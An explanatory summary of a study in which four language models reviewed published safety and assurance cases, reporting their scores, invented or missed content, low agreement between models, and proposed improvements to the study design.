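A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, so reviewers may spend much of their time working out what the argument is. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help. They gave four models the text of four published assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. These covered a lane-management system, the movement-prediction part of Baidu's Apollo driving software, a painkiller pump and a messaging server.

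The models reviewed each case in four ways: whether the evidence connected to the claims, whether the structure was valid, whether the wording was clear and complete, and whether the argument was convincing. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, they produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average score of 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and an example. With only a general description of the task, it scored 2.92. Even with the better instructions, its reviews were more informative than useful. They identified a lack of evidence in the pump's safety case for the claim that overinfusion (giving too much of the drug) was under control. They also identified a possible defeater in the Apollo case, where two claims relied on the same testing logs, which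 might not cover both.

All four models sometimes invented content or missed claims that had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that the pump case contained no evidence of protection against giving too little of the drug, apparently because two claims had the same label. The models also flagged the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't supplied.

In nine of 12 comparisons, the models' ratings of the cases agreed less often than expected by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This may be partly because most ratings were near the middle of the rating scale, which left little difference between cases for the models to agree on.

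Much stronger models are now available, so these error rates are out of date. The researchers also had no complete list of the flaws, so they couldn't measure what share the models found, and no human reviewers did the same task for comparison. Researchers could fix both problems by planting known flaws in several safety cases and giving the cases to both people and models. They should include the underlying test results, since a model given only the argument could not have discovered how often SMIRK missed the construction worker. They should also test people working with models, because automation bias could affect reviewers too.
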